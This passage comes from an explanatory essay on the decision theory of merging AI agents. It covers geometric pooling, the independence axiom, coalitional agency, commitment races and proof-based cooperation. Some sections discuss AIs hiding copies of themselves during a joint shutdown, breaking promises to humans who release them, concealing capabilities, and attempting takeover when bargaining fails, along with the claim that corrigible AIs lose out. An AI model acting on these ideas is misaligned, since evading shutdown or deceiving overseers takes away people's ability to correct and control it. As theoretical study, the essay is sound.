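Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions and with at least three possible states, a group can avoid this only by using a weighted *geometric* average of its members' beliefs. With two equal members, this means multiplying their probabilities for each state, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The group's utilities remain a weighted sum. But the geometric average makes matters worse in the safe example. If the lock has 1,000 combinations and each AI spreads its remaining 10% evenly over the other 999, each AI's guess gets a probability of only about 8%. The merged agent's beliefs would stay consistent over time, but the AIs would still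 refuse to build it.

### When can every member gain from pooling?

Geometric averaging looks better in a model where beliefs and goals are the same thing. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the agent predicts and what it tries to bring about. They define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, because most neural networks learn by raising the log-probability of their training data. An agent gains from a merger if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow its own.

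Suppose two agents give three outcomes the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). The geometric average of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, is about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041). It raises each agent's expected utility from −0.375 to −0.360 because it moves probability from the two outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour. The ordinary average, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), would lower each agent's expected utility to −0.417.

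Lee and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes, geometric pooling can make every member strictly better off, though only for suitable combinations of members. Ordinary averaging can never do this. They compare averaging to picking a member at random and letting it dictate the result, which can be very bad for the others.

It is also impossible for both members to gain when there are only two outcomes. The pooled probability of the first outcome then lies between the two members' probabilities. The member with the lower probability gains only if it favours the first outcome, so its probability must be above ½. The member with the higher probability gains only if it favours the second outcome, so its probability for the first must be below ½. These conditions can't both hold, because the lower probability would have to exceed the higher one.

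For some groups, no set of positive weights leaves every member better off. Such agents could still agree to merge, because the model assumes a generous alternative to merging, in which outcomes follow a member's own distribution if it stays out. Agents that share a world and want different things can't all have that. If the real alternative is a destructive conflict, they may accept a merger that fails the model's test.

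Lee and colleagues also show that when a merged agent joins a larger group, it can gain while one of the smaller agents that formed it loses. If the smaller agents still had a say, the one that loses might veto the deal.

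## Must agents that can merge give up the independence axiom?

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs would both accept a coin toss, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities never strictly prefers the toss to both guaranteed outcomes. Under the independence axiom, an agent that rates paperclips at least as highly as staples must also rate guaranteed paperclips at least as highly as any lottery between the two. One reply is to toss the coin before building the merged agent. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the axiom instead.

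### Multiplying instead of adding

Garrabrant calls the alternative geometric rationality. A geometrically rational agent has several weighted utility functions, each with fixed bounds, here 0 and 1. It scores a lottery by calculating the expected utility under each function and then taking the weighted geometric mean of the results. With two equally weighted functions, the score is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, so the agent can rank lotteries by the product.

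An agent that puts all its weight on one utility function is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but an agent that gives weight to more than one may strictly prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain. In Dai's example, certain paperclips score 0.98 × 0 = 0, certain staples also score 0, and a coin toss between them scores 0.49 × 0.48 ≈ 0.24.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, treated as one agent, who are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They will hear about the job next week, and they think he has an 80% chance of getting it. The utilities below fit this story.

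| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.3696 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta is the better fallback, because Bob already expects to do so well that it is fair for Alice to get her choice in the remaining cases. This violates independence, because mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options reverses the couple's preference between them.

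The reversal depends on how likely California is. If the couple must choose one fallback, Atlanta is better whenever the chance of California is above one half. At exactly one half, both policies score 0.30, and the couple would rather toss a coin between them, which scores 0.45 × 0.675 ≈ 0.304.

Multiplying also removes the need to choose a scale for each party's utilities, since doubling all of Bob's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the zero point can change the ranking. Adding 1 to all of Bob's numbers would make Atlanta (0.72) better than Boston (0.60) even without California.

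A commenter objected that the couple could do better by moving to Boston and having Bob compensate Alice. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum. In the example, the decision is so large that no such compensation is available.

Geometrically rational agents with the same beliefs can merge by taking a weighted geometric mean of their scores, and the merged agent is also geometrically rational. This is the form that closure under merging requires, but each agent would still have to check that merging was better for it than staying separate.

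### Why the couple need not lose money

Someone who noticed the couple's preferences might try to profit from them. Suppose their fallback is initially Boston. They pay a small fee to change it to Atlanta, because 0.3696 is more than 0.36. The job then falls through. If they compare the two cities afresh, Boston scores 0.20 and Atlanta 0.12, so they pay a second fee to change back. They have paid twice to end up with the fallback they started with. Philosophers call this a money pump.

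The economist Peter Hammond gave a general argument from sequences of choices to independence in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), and developed it in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). As *On The Independence Axiom* presents it, the argument assumes that the agent follows through on its plans and that it considers only what is still possible when it chooses. Suppose a chance event will either give the agent C or let it choose between A and B.

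1. Before the event, the agent prefers the plan "choose A if I get to choose" to the plan "choose B if I get to choose". Each plan amounts to a lottery that includes the same chance of C.
2. Because it follows through, it will choose A if it gets to choose.
3. By then C is impossible, so the agent ignores it and chooses as it would if A and B had been the only options all along. It must therefore prefer A to B in that simpler case too.
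4. So its preference between the two plans matches its preference between A and B, whatever C is. This is the independence axiom.

Ihor Kendiukhov, who wrote the essay, points out that an agent can stop the money pump just by following through on its plan. It can do that and still violate independence, provided it gives up the second premise. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy in 1990 under the name resolute choice. The agent picks the best plan for the whole sequence and carries it out without reconsidering.

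Garrabrant's couple is resolute in this sense. When the job falls through, they decline to pay for Boston, because they still take into account the possible worlds in which Bob got California.

A couple who couldn't keep to a plan might instead predict their later choices. Knowing that they would choose Boston, they would pay for a contract that committed them to Atlanta. Elliott Thornley noted in a comment on Kendiukhov's essay that this is also a money pump on the usual definition, because the couple pay for something they could have had for free. Kendiukhov accepted the correction, so the defence depends on resolute choice.

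Thornley also objected to resolute choice, citing Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends independence with a money-pump argument. Suppose the job has fallen through and the couple is about to move to Atlanta. If they now prefer Boston, they are acting against their preferences, which seems irrational. If they now prefer Atlanta, their preferences have changed, which does not defend the ones they had before.

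Kendiukhov replied that a resolute agent's preferences were always about the whole plan and never changed. On this view, the couple's preference for Boston over Atlanta applied only to the case in which California was never possible. That is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks an agent should judge each act by what it can still achieve. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes this more local view. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute.

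As with the coin toss, the deal must also bind the loser. Once the job has fallen through, Bob himself prefers Boston, by 0.5 to 0.2, so he has a reason to break the agreement if he still controls his share of the resources.

### From copies to possible worlds

Doubts about independence are older than Garrabrant's proposal and helped to produce UDT. Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, began with the usual reason for accepting the axiom, which is that only one possible world is actual, so what you want in one shouldn't depend on what happens in another. This reasoning fails when you know what the world is like but are unsure where you are in it, because the events at every location you might occupy actually happen.

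In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be that one. You want at least one of you to get the vaccine that works. You have a 50% chance of success if you both press A or both press B, and are certain to succeed if you both press C. The value to you of getting vaccine A therefore depends on what the other one gets.

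Vladimir Nesov replied that the same is true of every kind of uncertainty, since agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other, and that the agent should therefore choose a whole strategy at once. Dai wondered whether all sufficiently reflective agents, across all possible worlds, would then adopt a single compromise set of preferences, and noted that these might not take the form of expected utility. Two months later, Dai drew on this discussion to write up UDT. That version still maximised expected utility under mathematical uncertainty, but only as a placeholder. In a comment on Kendiukhov's essay, Dai said the problem was still open as far as he knew.

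In a December 2022 answer to the forum question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Garrabrant went further and concluded that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to see utility theory as a mistake. Every argument for utility functions that Garrabrant knew of assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds in which you would have observed something else. Reflectively stable agents keep caring about those worlds. Another answer in the thread defended expected-utility maximisers as useful models because they may be *close* to stable under self-modification.

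Kendiukhov's essay connects Garrabrant's remark with resolute choice and with ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Peters recommends that an agent maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Such an agent ranks gambles by the expected logarithm of wealth if its gains and losses are proportional to its wealth, and by expected wealth if they are fixed amounts. Kendiukhov argues that the agent violates independence because its evaluation of one gamble depends on the others it faces.

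Commenters were not convinced. One argued that an ordinary agent maximising the expected logarithm of its final wealth would behave almost identically over a long series of bets, since it is nearly neutral about risks that are small compared with its wealth. Kendiukhov replied that the two agents differ over fixed-amount gambles, where only the ordinary agent remains cautious. Another commenter observed that sticking to a plan is no evidence of violating independence, because agents that satisfy the axiom stick to their plans too. The example would have to show the growth-maximising agent following its plan even though a fresh look at its remaining options would favour something else. Garrabrant's couple is a clearer case of this.

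### Does an updateless agent have to violate the axiom?

UDT is updateless, but as usually stated it maximises expected utility over whole policies, and Garrabrant accepts this description. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is a lottery with equal chances of losing $10 and gaining $100, and refusing gives $0 for certain. An agent can rank these lotteries by expected value without violating independence.

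The case doesn't violate the axiom, though it seems to because the updateless agent gives up $10 that you would normally rather keep. The axiom compares two options that have been mixed with the *same* third lottery. Here the policies differ on tails as well as on heads, since only an agent whose policy is to pay gets the $100. The same is true of Dai's buttons. If you describe the results for both people together, you can give "one of us gets a working vaccine" an ordinary utility and maximise its expected value.

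In the couple's case, California is the same in both policies. The couple violates independence because it multiplies expected utilities, and being updateless only protects it from the money pump.

Even this violation disappears if Alice and Bob merge by building an agent for the particular problem they face, such as one that maximises twice Alice's utility plus Bob's. California scores 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8, Atlanta scores 2 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4, and Boston scores 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. The agent chooses California if it can and Atlanta otherwise, just as the geometric couple does. When the job falls through, it strictly prefers Atlanta, so it needs no resolve to keep to the plan. Any weight on Alice's utility between 1.5 and 4 times the weight on Bob's gives the same result.

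If California had never been possible, the couple would have chosen Boston, which requires weighting Alice's utility at most 1.5 times as heavily as Bob's. The violation therefore appears only when we compare the agents they would build in different circumstances. Once they have built one, it can satisfy the axiom. The same is true of maximisers whose weights come from Nash bargaining.

Nesov replies on Garrabrant's behalf that the usual arguments for expected utility require an agent's separate decisions to be consistent with one another, but an updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy. This is a good reason to doubt that such an agent must satisfy independence, though it doesn't show that the agent must violate it.

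### A theorem about another kind of stability

Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* proves a result that may seem to settle this question. Savage's Sure Thing Principle is a close relative of independence. In Gallow's causal version, if your choice has no effect on whether some event happens, and two acts are equally rational if it doesn't happen, then you can compare the acts by supposing that it does.

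Gallow calls a theory stable if its advice doesn't change as you become more or less confident about what you will choose. CDT is not stable. Suppose you travel back in time to save the library of Alexandria and can stop only one of two generals. One of them has orders to burn it, and you know from history that it burned. The more confident you are that you will stop the general on the left, the more likely it is that the one on the right has the orders, so CDT recommends stopping the one on the right. But as you become confident that you will stop the one on the right, CDT switches to recommending that you stop the one on the left.

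The theorem is that no stable theory can satisfy the Sure Thing Principle together with two modest conditions. The first is that an option is irrational if it is certain to turn out below some fixed level that every other option is certain to exceed. The second is that an agent that is neutral about risk should treat an expected value like a known one. The proof can be presented using three games, in each of which you choose box A or box B.

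1. A perfect predictor has put a prize worth 1 in whichever box you *won't* choose. The boxes are in symmetrical positions, so a stable theory must rate them equally.
2. The second game is the same, except that there is a 10% chance, whatever you choose, that the prize is in A regardless. A is better if this happens, and otherwise the boxes are equal. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is the more rational choice.
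3. The third game is like the first, except that both boxes may already contain ½. This turns out to be so for 20% of people who choose A and nobody who chooses B. Since the boxes are worth the same in that case, the Sure Thing Principle lets you ignore it, so the boxes are equal.

But the second and third games have the same expected values. For people who choose A, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.9. For people who choose B, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. A stable theory would therefore have to give the same advice in both games, which is impossible.

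A decision theory can be stable in Gallow's sense without being reflectively stable. EDT is an example, because an EDT agent would pay to rewrite itself before a counterfactual mugging. The theorem therefore doesn't show that agents must give up independence to keep their decision theory or to merge.

### What counts as an outcome?

A defender of independence can also deny that the couple violates it. "Atlanta after a good chance of California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" could count as different outcomes with different utilities. One of Garrabrant's commenters proposed a version of this, in which the couple's utility function depends on whether the job offer came.

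People defend independence against the Allais paradox in the same way. Many people prefer €1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second pair of options comes from the first by replacing an 89% chance of €1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence forbids this combination of preferences. Thornley replies that getting nothing is worse if you have just passed up a sure million, because you will be more disappointed. That makes it a different outcome from getting nothing in the second pair, so the preferences don't violate independence.

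Kendiukhov objects that if an outcome's description can include anything, no behaviour could violate the axiom. But some redescriptions have testable consequences. A commenter suggested offering people the same gambles on behalf of a charity and never telling them the result. If disappointment explains the pattern, the pattern should disappear in that test.

The redescription is less convincing for the couple. Their choice depends on how *likely* California was, so the outcome would have to be described as something like "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California". Neither Alice nor Bob cares about that chance once it has passed, so a merged agent that did would have gained a concern that neither of them had.

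Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of the independence axiom, as Kendiukhov describes it, uses a stricter standard. Fallenstein imagines a genie that compares complete plans for every possible situation and describes outcomes using only what you value for its own sake. If you care that a coin toss decided something, the description of the outcome includes the toss. Kendiukhov accepts that independence is nearly trivial for such a genie but doubts that an agent making decisions over time should reason like one. This doubt applies less to an updateless agent, which also evaluates whole plans from the outset.

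### Where does the plan start?

An agent that multiplied expected utilities again at every decision could leave both parties worse off. Gustafsson (2021) proves this in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* for a family of rules that give priority to whoever has the worse prospects. These rules transform each person's expected wellbeing with a function that has diminishing returns, then add up the results. The logarithm is one such function, and adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying, so the result covers Garrabrant's rule with equal weights.

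Suppose a fair coin will land before the merged agent chooses. On heads, the agent can give Alice and Bob 0.5 each, or give Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.25. On tails, it has the same options with Alice and Bob swapped. Once the coin has landed, the even split scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the uneven one scores 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so the agent always splits evenly and each person gets 0.5. Always choosing the uneven split would have given each person an expected ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.575.

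An updateless agent avoids this loss by choosing its plan before the toss. But Gustafsson asks why the plan should start then, since any starting point in the past seems arbitrary. If each person's plan starts with their own first decision, the problem returns when Alice makes the choice on heads and Bob makes it on tails. If everyone's plan starts at the beginning of time, it isn't clear what wellbeing to expect for people who might never have existed. An agent that sticks to the plan will also knowingly leave Bob with 0.25 after heads, although the rule is meant to prioritize the worse off.

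For a voluntary merger, the moment of agreement is a natural starting point, because each party has to accept the terms then. In one version of Garrabrant's story, the couple have never compared Atlanta with Boston when the job falls through, and they follow the plan they *would* have made if they had thought about it earlier. That plan depends on how much earlier. Suppose the chance of California was 80% a month ago and fell to 30% last week, after a bad interview. A month ago they would have planned to move to Atlanta, but last week they would have chosen Boston, by 0.26 to about 0.24.

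### Coalitions instead of weighted sums

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had recently left the AI company OpenAI, proposed a larger change in 2025. He wants a theory of agency that applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries, all of which contain parties that partly compete. Under his proposal, which he calls coalitional agency, a merged agent is a coalition whose members keep some control over what it does.

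Ngo objects to weighted sums because, when the frontier is flat, the parties need a coin toss and the loser has a strong reason to back out. Ngo also objects that the parties can't foresee every situation the merged agent will face, and that when something unexpected happens, the agent has no way beyond the weights to respect their separate interests.

Agents may also lie about what they want. If two agents each value a share *s* of a cake at √*s* and the merged agent maximizes the sum of their utilities, one of them can get 80% instead of half by claiming to value every share twice as highly as it does. This lie gains nothing if the merged agent maximizes the product instead, because doubling one agent's utilities doesn't change which split is best. Other lies still work. An agent that falsely claims to value its share at *s* rather than √*s* gets two thirds of the cake.

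Ngo therefore wants merged agents to use *incentive-compatible* procedures, which are procedures that each member does best by following honestly. The simplest example is for one agent to cut the cake and the other to choose a piece. The cutter can guarantee itself half by its own standards if it cuts evenly, and nobody has to report a utility function. For larger coalitions, Ngo suggests a combination of methods:

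- To form beliefs, members trade in a prediction market, where they profit by correcting prices they think are wrong.
- To choose actions, members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, so a member loses money if it bids more than its plan turns out to be worth.
- To settle what counts as a reward, members vote. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each member's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that member's share of the vote.

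The members of the coalition would bargain over which procedures to adopt, because they can't bargain in advance over every outcome. Such a coalition need not have a single set of beliefs or goals, so the question of whether its preferences satisfy independence may not arise.

One commenter objected that merging AIs would want a Pareto-optimal result, which leads back to maximising a weighted sum, with a coin toss where necessary. Ngo replied that this assumes the parties can build whatever agent they like. In a marriage, one partner could make every decision while taking the other's wishes into account, and the couple's choices would be perfectly consistent. But few people would trust a partner with that much power, so couples accept some inefficiency to let both keep a say. Ngo's case against weighted sums is therefore strongest where the parties can't verify what they are building or what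 the others want.

Another commenter argued that incentive compatibility rules out very little, because any procedure that rewards lying can be made incentive-compatible by giving each member an assistant that tells the best lies on its behalf. The members then do best by being honest with their assistants, but the results are the same as before. A third commenter worried that an agent made of competing parts would be hard to keep stable, since its goals could shift as the balance between the parts changed. Ngo's proposal is a research programme and does not include a theorem that rules this out.

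Conversely, if expected-utility maximisers can merge easily, other agents may have a reason to become maximisers, so that they can join a winning coalition or defend themselves against one. The commenter who raised this possibility feared that agents would do this before they understood what they really wanted. Ngo thought that ease of merging depends less on maximising expected utility than on having simple goals that others can identify. For example, if a small council were deciding the future of AI, a dictatorship could join in exchange for a seat for its ruler, but a democracy would find it harder to agree on what to ask for.

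## How would a merger be carried out, and is it the same problem as self-modification?

The case for merging by weighted sum assumes that the parties can build whatever agent they like and be sure of what they have built. A comment under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 forum post by Vladimir Slepnev, suggests how two AIs might do this:

1. They bargain over a design for a joint AI, using any means of communication.
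2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. The originals shut down, and the new AI pursues the combined goals.

According to the commenter, neither AI has to prove it is rational, because they can arrange the process so that any deviation by one helps the other.

The first step must produce a design that is exact enough to check and that each party expects to serve its goals at least as well as it could alone. The second step must guarantee that the finished AI matches this design, with no hidden instruction that favours one party once the transfer is complete.

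The third step must ensure that neither party gains by stopping partway. Suppose each AI starts with 50 units of resources, and the joint AI will divide its efforts evenly between their goals. If AI A hands over everything first, AI B can keep its own 50 units and still get half the benefit of A's. Now suppose they take turns transferring one unit at a time, and program the joint AI to work only for the other party if one of them stops. If B stops when A has transferred 10 units and B has transferred 9, B has 41 units left. A has 40, plus the 19 that the joint AI now spends entirely on A's goals. Under this rule, neither AI can gain by stopping at any point. The protection is weaker if some resources matter more than others, since an AI that transferred its factories first and its weapons last might be able to seize the factories back.

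The last step must leave no working copy of either original. Another commenter, who had found a new form of cheating in almost every business deal, pointed out that each side could cheat during a simultaneous shutdown. The originals should own nothing by then, which limits what a survivor could do, but a program can hide copies of itself far more easily than a person can hide.

### Checking a new agent

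The second step relies on Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to check than an existing one. An existing AI can send its partner some source code, but the partner can't be sure that the AI runs that code. If the parties assemble the new AI together, on hardware that both have inspected, both know what code the new AI contains.

Parties that know an AI's code may still be unable to predict what it will do. In 2013, programmers held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) notes that analysing this code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A new AI may have an advantage here too, because the parties can choose a design that both find easy to analyse. But such a design may be less capable, and a much cleverer party could propose one with a flaw that only it can see.

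Dai also considered minds that cannot merge. If they can modify themselves, the members of a group could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement. This again raises the problem of checking existing agents. The process might also stop at two groups, because no third party would be left to verify and enforce an agreement between them.

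### If merging is cheap

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so preserving our legal institutions for them would probably be futile. Dai was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared people living among far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country. Retirees mostly need laws that protect their property, so Hanson hoped that the machines would keep the peace with people by the same laws they used among themselves.

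The other consequence is that a corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change how it works, seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. If merging is a large competitive advantage, corrigible AIs will lose out. Dai concluded that anyone trying to make a safe AI that can compete must also preserve its ability to coordinate with others.

A commenter objected that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, because their goals may be spread through a neural network. Dai replied that the AIs might only need to isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, then build an AI that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If evaluation is too entangled with everything else, AIs with separable goals should outcompete the rest, because they can merge. Dai added that AIs without utility functions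 could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise.

The last answer seems the strongest, since the four steps don't require a utility function. But it makes the second step harder, because without a formula for the agreed goals, the parties have less to check the new AI against.

### Who sets the weights?

A weighted sum can represent any Pareto-optimal deal, so two AIs that agree to maximise a weighted sum still have to bargain over the weights. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post thought bargaining was a big obstacle to human cooperation and would be one for AIs too. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nothing enforces the result, A will attack anyway after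 losing the roll, and B's risk of conquest rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

A secure merger would solve this problem, because neither party could attack once the joint AI held all the resources. The parties would still have to agree on terms. One participant in the discussion under Slepnev's post expected AIs to predict how a war would go and divide their resources accordingly. For example, if a war against a paperclip maximiser would destroy 40 units of resources, it would be better to merge and use 20 for paperclips. Another participant replied that this rewards the paperclip maximiser for making a war against it more destructive, which could start an arms race.

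The AIs may also disagree about who would win. A third participant cited the political scientist James Fearon, who concluded that rational states go to war instead of striking a deal essentially because they have private information or can't commit to the deal. An AI with a secret weapon wants a larger share, but revealing the weapon may make it useless. Its partner could build a successor that visibly promises a larger share if an inspection confirms the weapon. But then the partner has to reveal its own code, and the first AI reveals information just by mentioning that it has a secret.

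### Binding yourself before the merger

An agent that expects to merge may be able to improve its terms by rewriting itself first. Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide, and neither gets anything without a deal. If both are flexible, they split evenly. If one makes itself unable to accept less than 80 and the other finds out in time, the other takes 20 because it would otherwise get nothing. If both make themselves unable to accept less than 80, there is no deal.

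| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| **A binds itself to 80** | A gets 80, B gets 20 | Both get 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other AI binds itself. For each AI, binding itself is worth 80(1 − *p*) and staying flexible is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, so binding is better if *p* is below 0.6. If each AI binds itself with probability 0.6, neither can do better by changing its approach. But the merger then fails 36% of the time, and each AI expects only 32 units.

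The two tests interact because expecting a merger may give an agent a reason to modify itself that it wouldn't have alone. The tiling theorems assume that an agent gains no more by rewriting itself than by behaving the same way without a rewrite. This assumption fails if its partner would find a stubborn design credible but not a stubborn policy. The agent that negotiates the merger may therefore be of a different kind from the original.

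*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general pattern, a commitment race among agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. These agents give in to credible threats, and make threats when they expect others to give in. Each therefore wants to commit first, and may do so before it has thought enough to avoid a disaster. Who is first depends on what the agents have learned about each other, not on clock time. An agent that learns of its partner's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it.

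Even a short delay in verifying commitments can lead two AIs to lock in incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but need time to verify each other's demand. Both may lock in 60% before either sees the other's commitment. An AI could promise to back down if the demands clash, but this would encourage the other to demand more, so it may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

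AIs that want only a fair share can come into conflict too. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying by different bargaining rules. One uses Nash's rule, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose AI A values a share *s* at *s* and AI B values it at √*s*. Nash's rule gives A about 67%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62%. If A follows Nash's rule and B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A insists on about 67% and B on about 38%, which adds up to 105%.

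### Do updateless agents escape the race?

An updateless agent may not need to rewrite itself to hold out for 80 units. If "refuse anything less" is the best policy under its prior, it will follow that policy when the time comes. But its partner may have reached the same conclusion from a different prior. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early. The Center on Long-Term Risk also treats resolving to follow UDT as a commitment.

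Yudkowsky suggested a way to make early demands unprofitable. If someone demands 80 units and you think 50 is fair, you accept with a probability slightly below 50/80, or 62.5%. They then get slightly less than 50 units on average, so they would have done better to ask for 50. Small disagreements about fairness cause only a small expected loss under this policy. In the example above, B would accept A's demand for 67 units about 93% of the time.

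The policy deters agents that make demands only when doing so benefits them. But an agent that bound itself long ago, when it expected its partners to be more pliable, will still demand 80, and more than a third of its mergers will fail. Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was unsure that it had a good solution even in theory, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't derive his answer from first principles. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), proposed another solution. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the method would keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

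Another approach is to make failed bargaining less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one of the Center's examples, two AIs are negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the clash would lead one of them to trigger a doomsday device. They could keep the same demands but agree that, if they clash, each will attempt a takeover without using such a device. This doesn't settle the terms of a merger, and it is unclear when each AI would want to take part.

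Nate Soares has argued that following UDT, FDT or a related theory doesn't make an agent generous. A paperclip maximiser that follows one of these theories cooperates with partners whose choices depend on its own, because that gets it more paperclips, but it defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Suppose people are deciding whether to release such an AI in exchange for half the universe. If they can't tell whether it would keep the bargain, their decision doesn't depend on whether it would, so it gets more paperclips by breaking its word. A party to a merger is in much the same position as these people if it can't tell what the other party is building, because its decision to cooperate can't depend on what the other builds.

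### Cooperation by proof

If programs can read each other's code, they can make their choices depend on each other. The simplest method is to check for an exact copy. CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so even a trivial difference makes it defect.

FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem, which stops a proof-based agent from accepting its own copy as a successor, guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □ means "T proves".

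1. From the programs' code, T proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If T proves "A and B", it also proves each of them separately. T therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on their code being the same, so it also works for versions written in different programming languages. As long as T proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

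A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) provides a computer-checked framework for such results and notes that neither player can gain by replacing its program.

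### Is trusting a successor like trusting a partner?

Slepnev argues in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* that merging and self-modification are the same problem. In both cases, an agent needs to know that something as complex as itself will serve its goals, without being able to predict everything it will do. Slepnev suggests that an agent might as well judge a proposed rewrite with the code it uses to judge partners. Any good theory of cooperation between AIs would then also be a theory of stable self-modification, and neither problem could be much easier than the other.

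The idea came from Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. In its chocolate puzzle, a program has to take the chocolate and accept only good successors, meaning ones that do the same, and so on down the chain. Slepnev matched rules for accepting successors with strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Accepting no successor corresponds to defecting, and accepting only exact copies corresponds to CliqueBot.

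To imitate FairBot, Slepnev first tried a program X that accepts a successor Y if T proves "if X is good, then Y is good". X accepts itself, but it also accepts any program R that refuses chocolate. Let Q be the statement "if X is good, then R is good", and suppose T proves Q. Then X accepts R, so X is not good, and Q is true because its "if" clause is false. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, T proves Q, so X accepts R.

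Slepnev's second version counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y if T proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If T proves only truths, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and the same argument rules out every higher number of steps. X also accepts itself, because nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself. Dai suggested another rule by email: accept Y if T proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept.

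The puzzle supports the thesis less than it may seem to. Löb's theorem explains why the first version of X fails, but the argument for the second version doesn't use the theorem.

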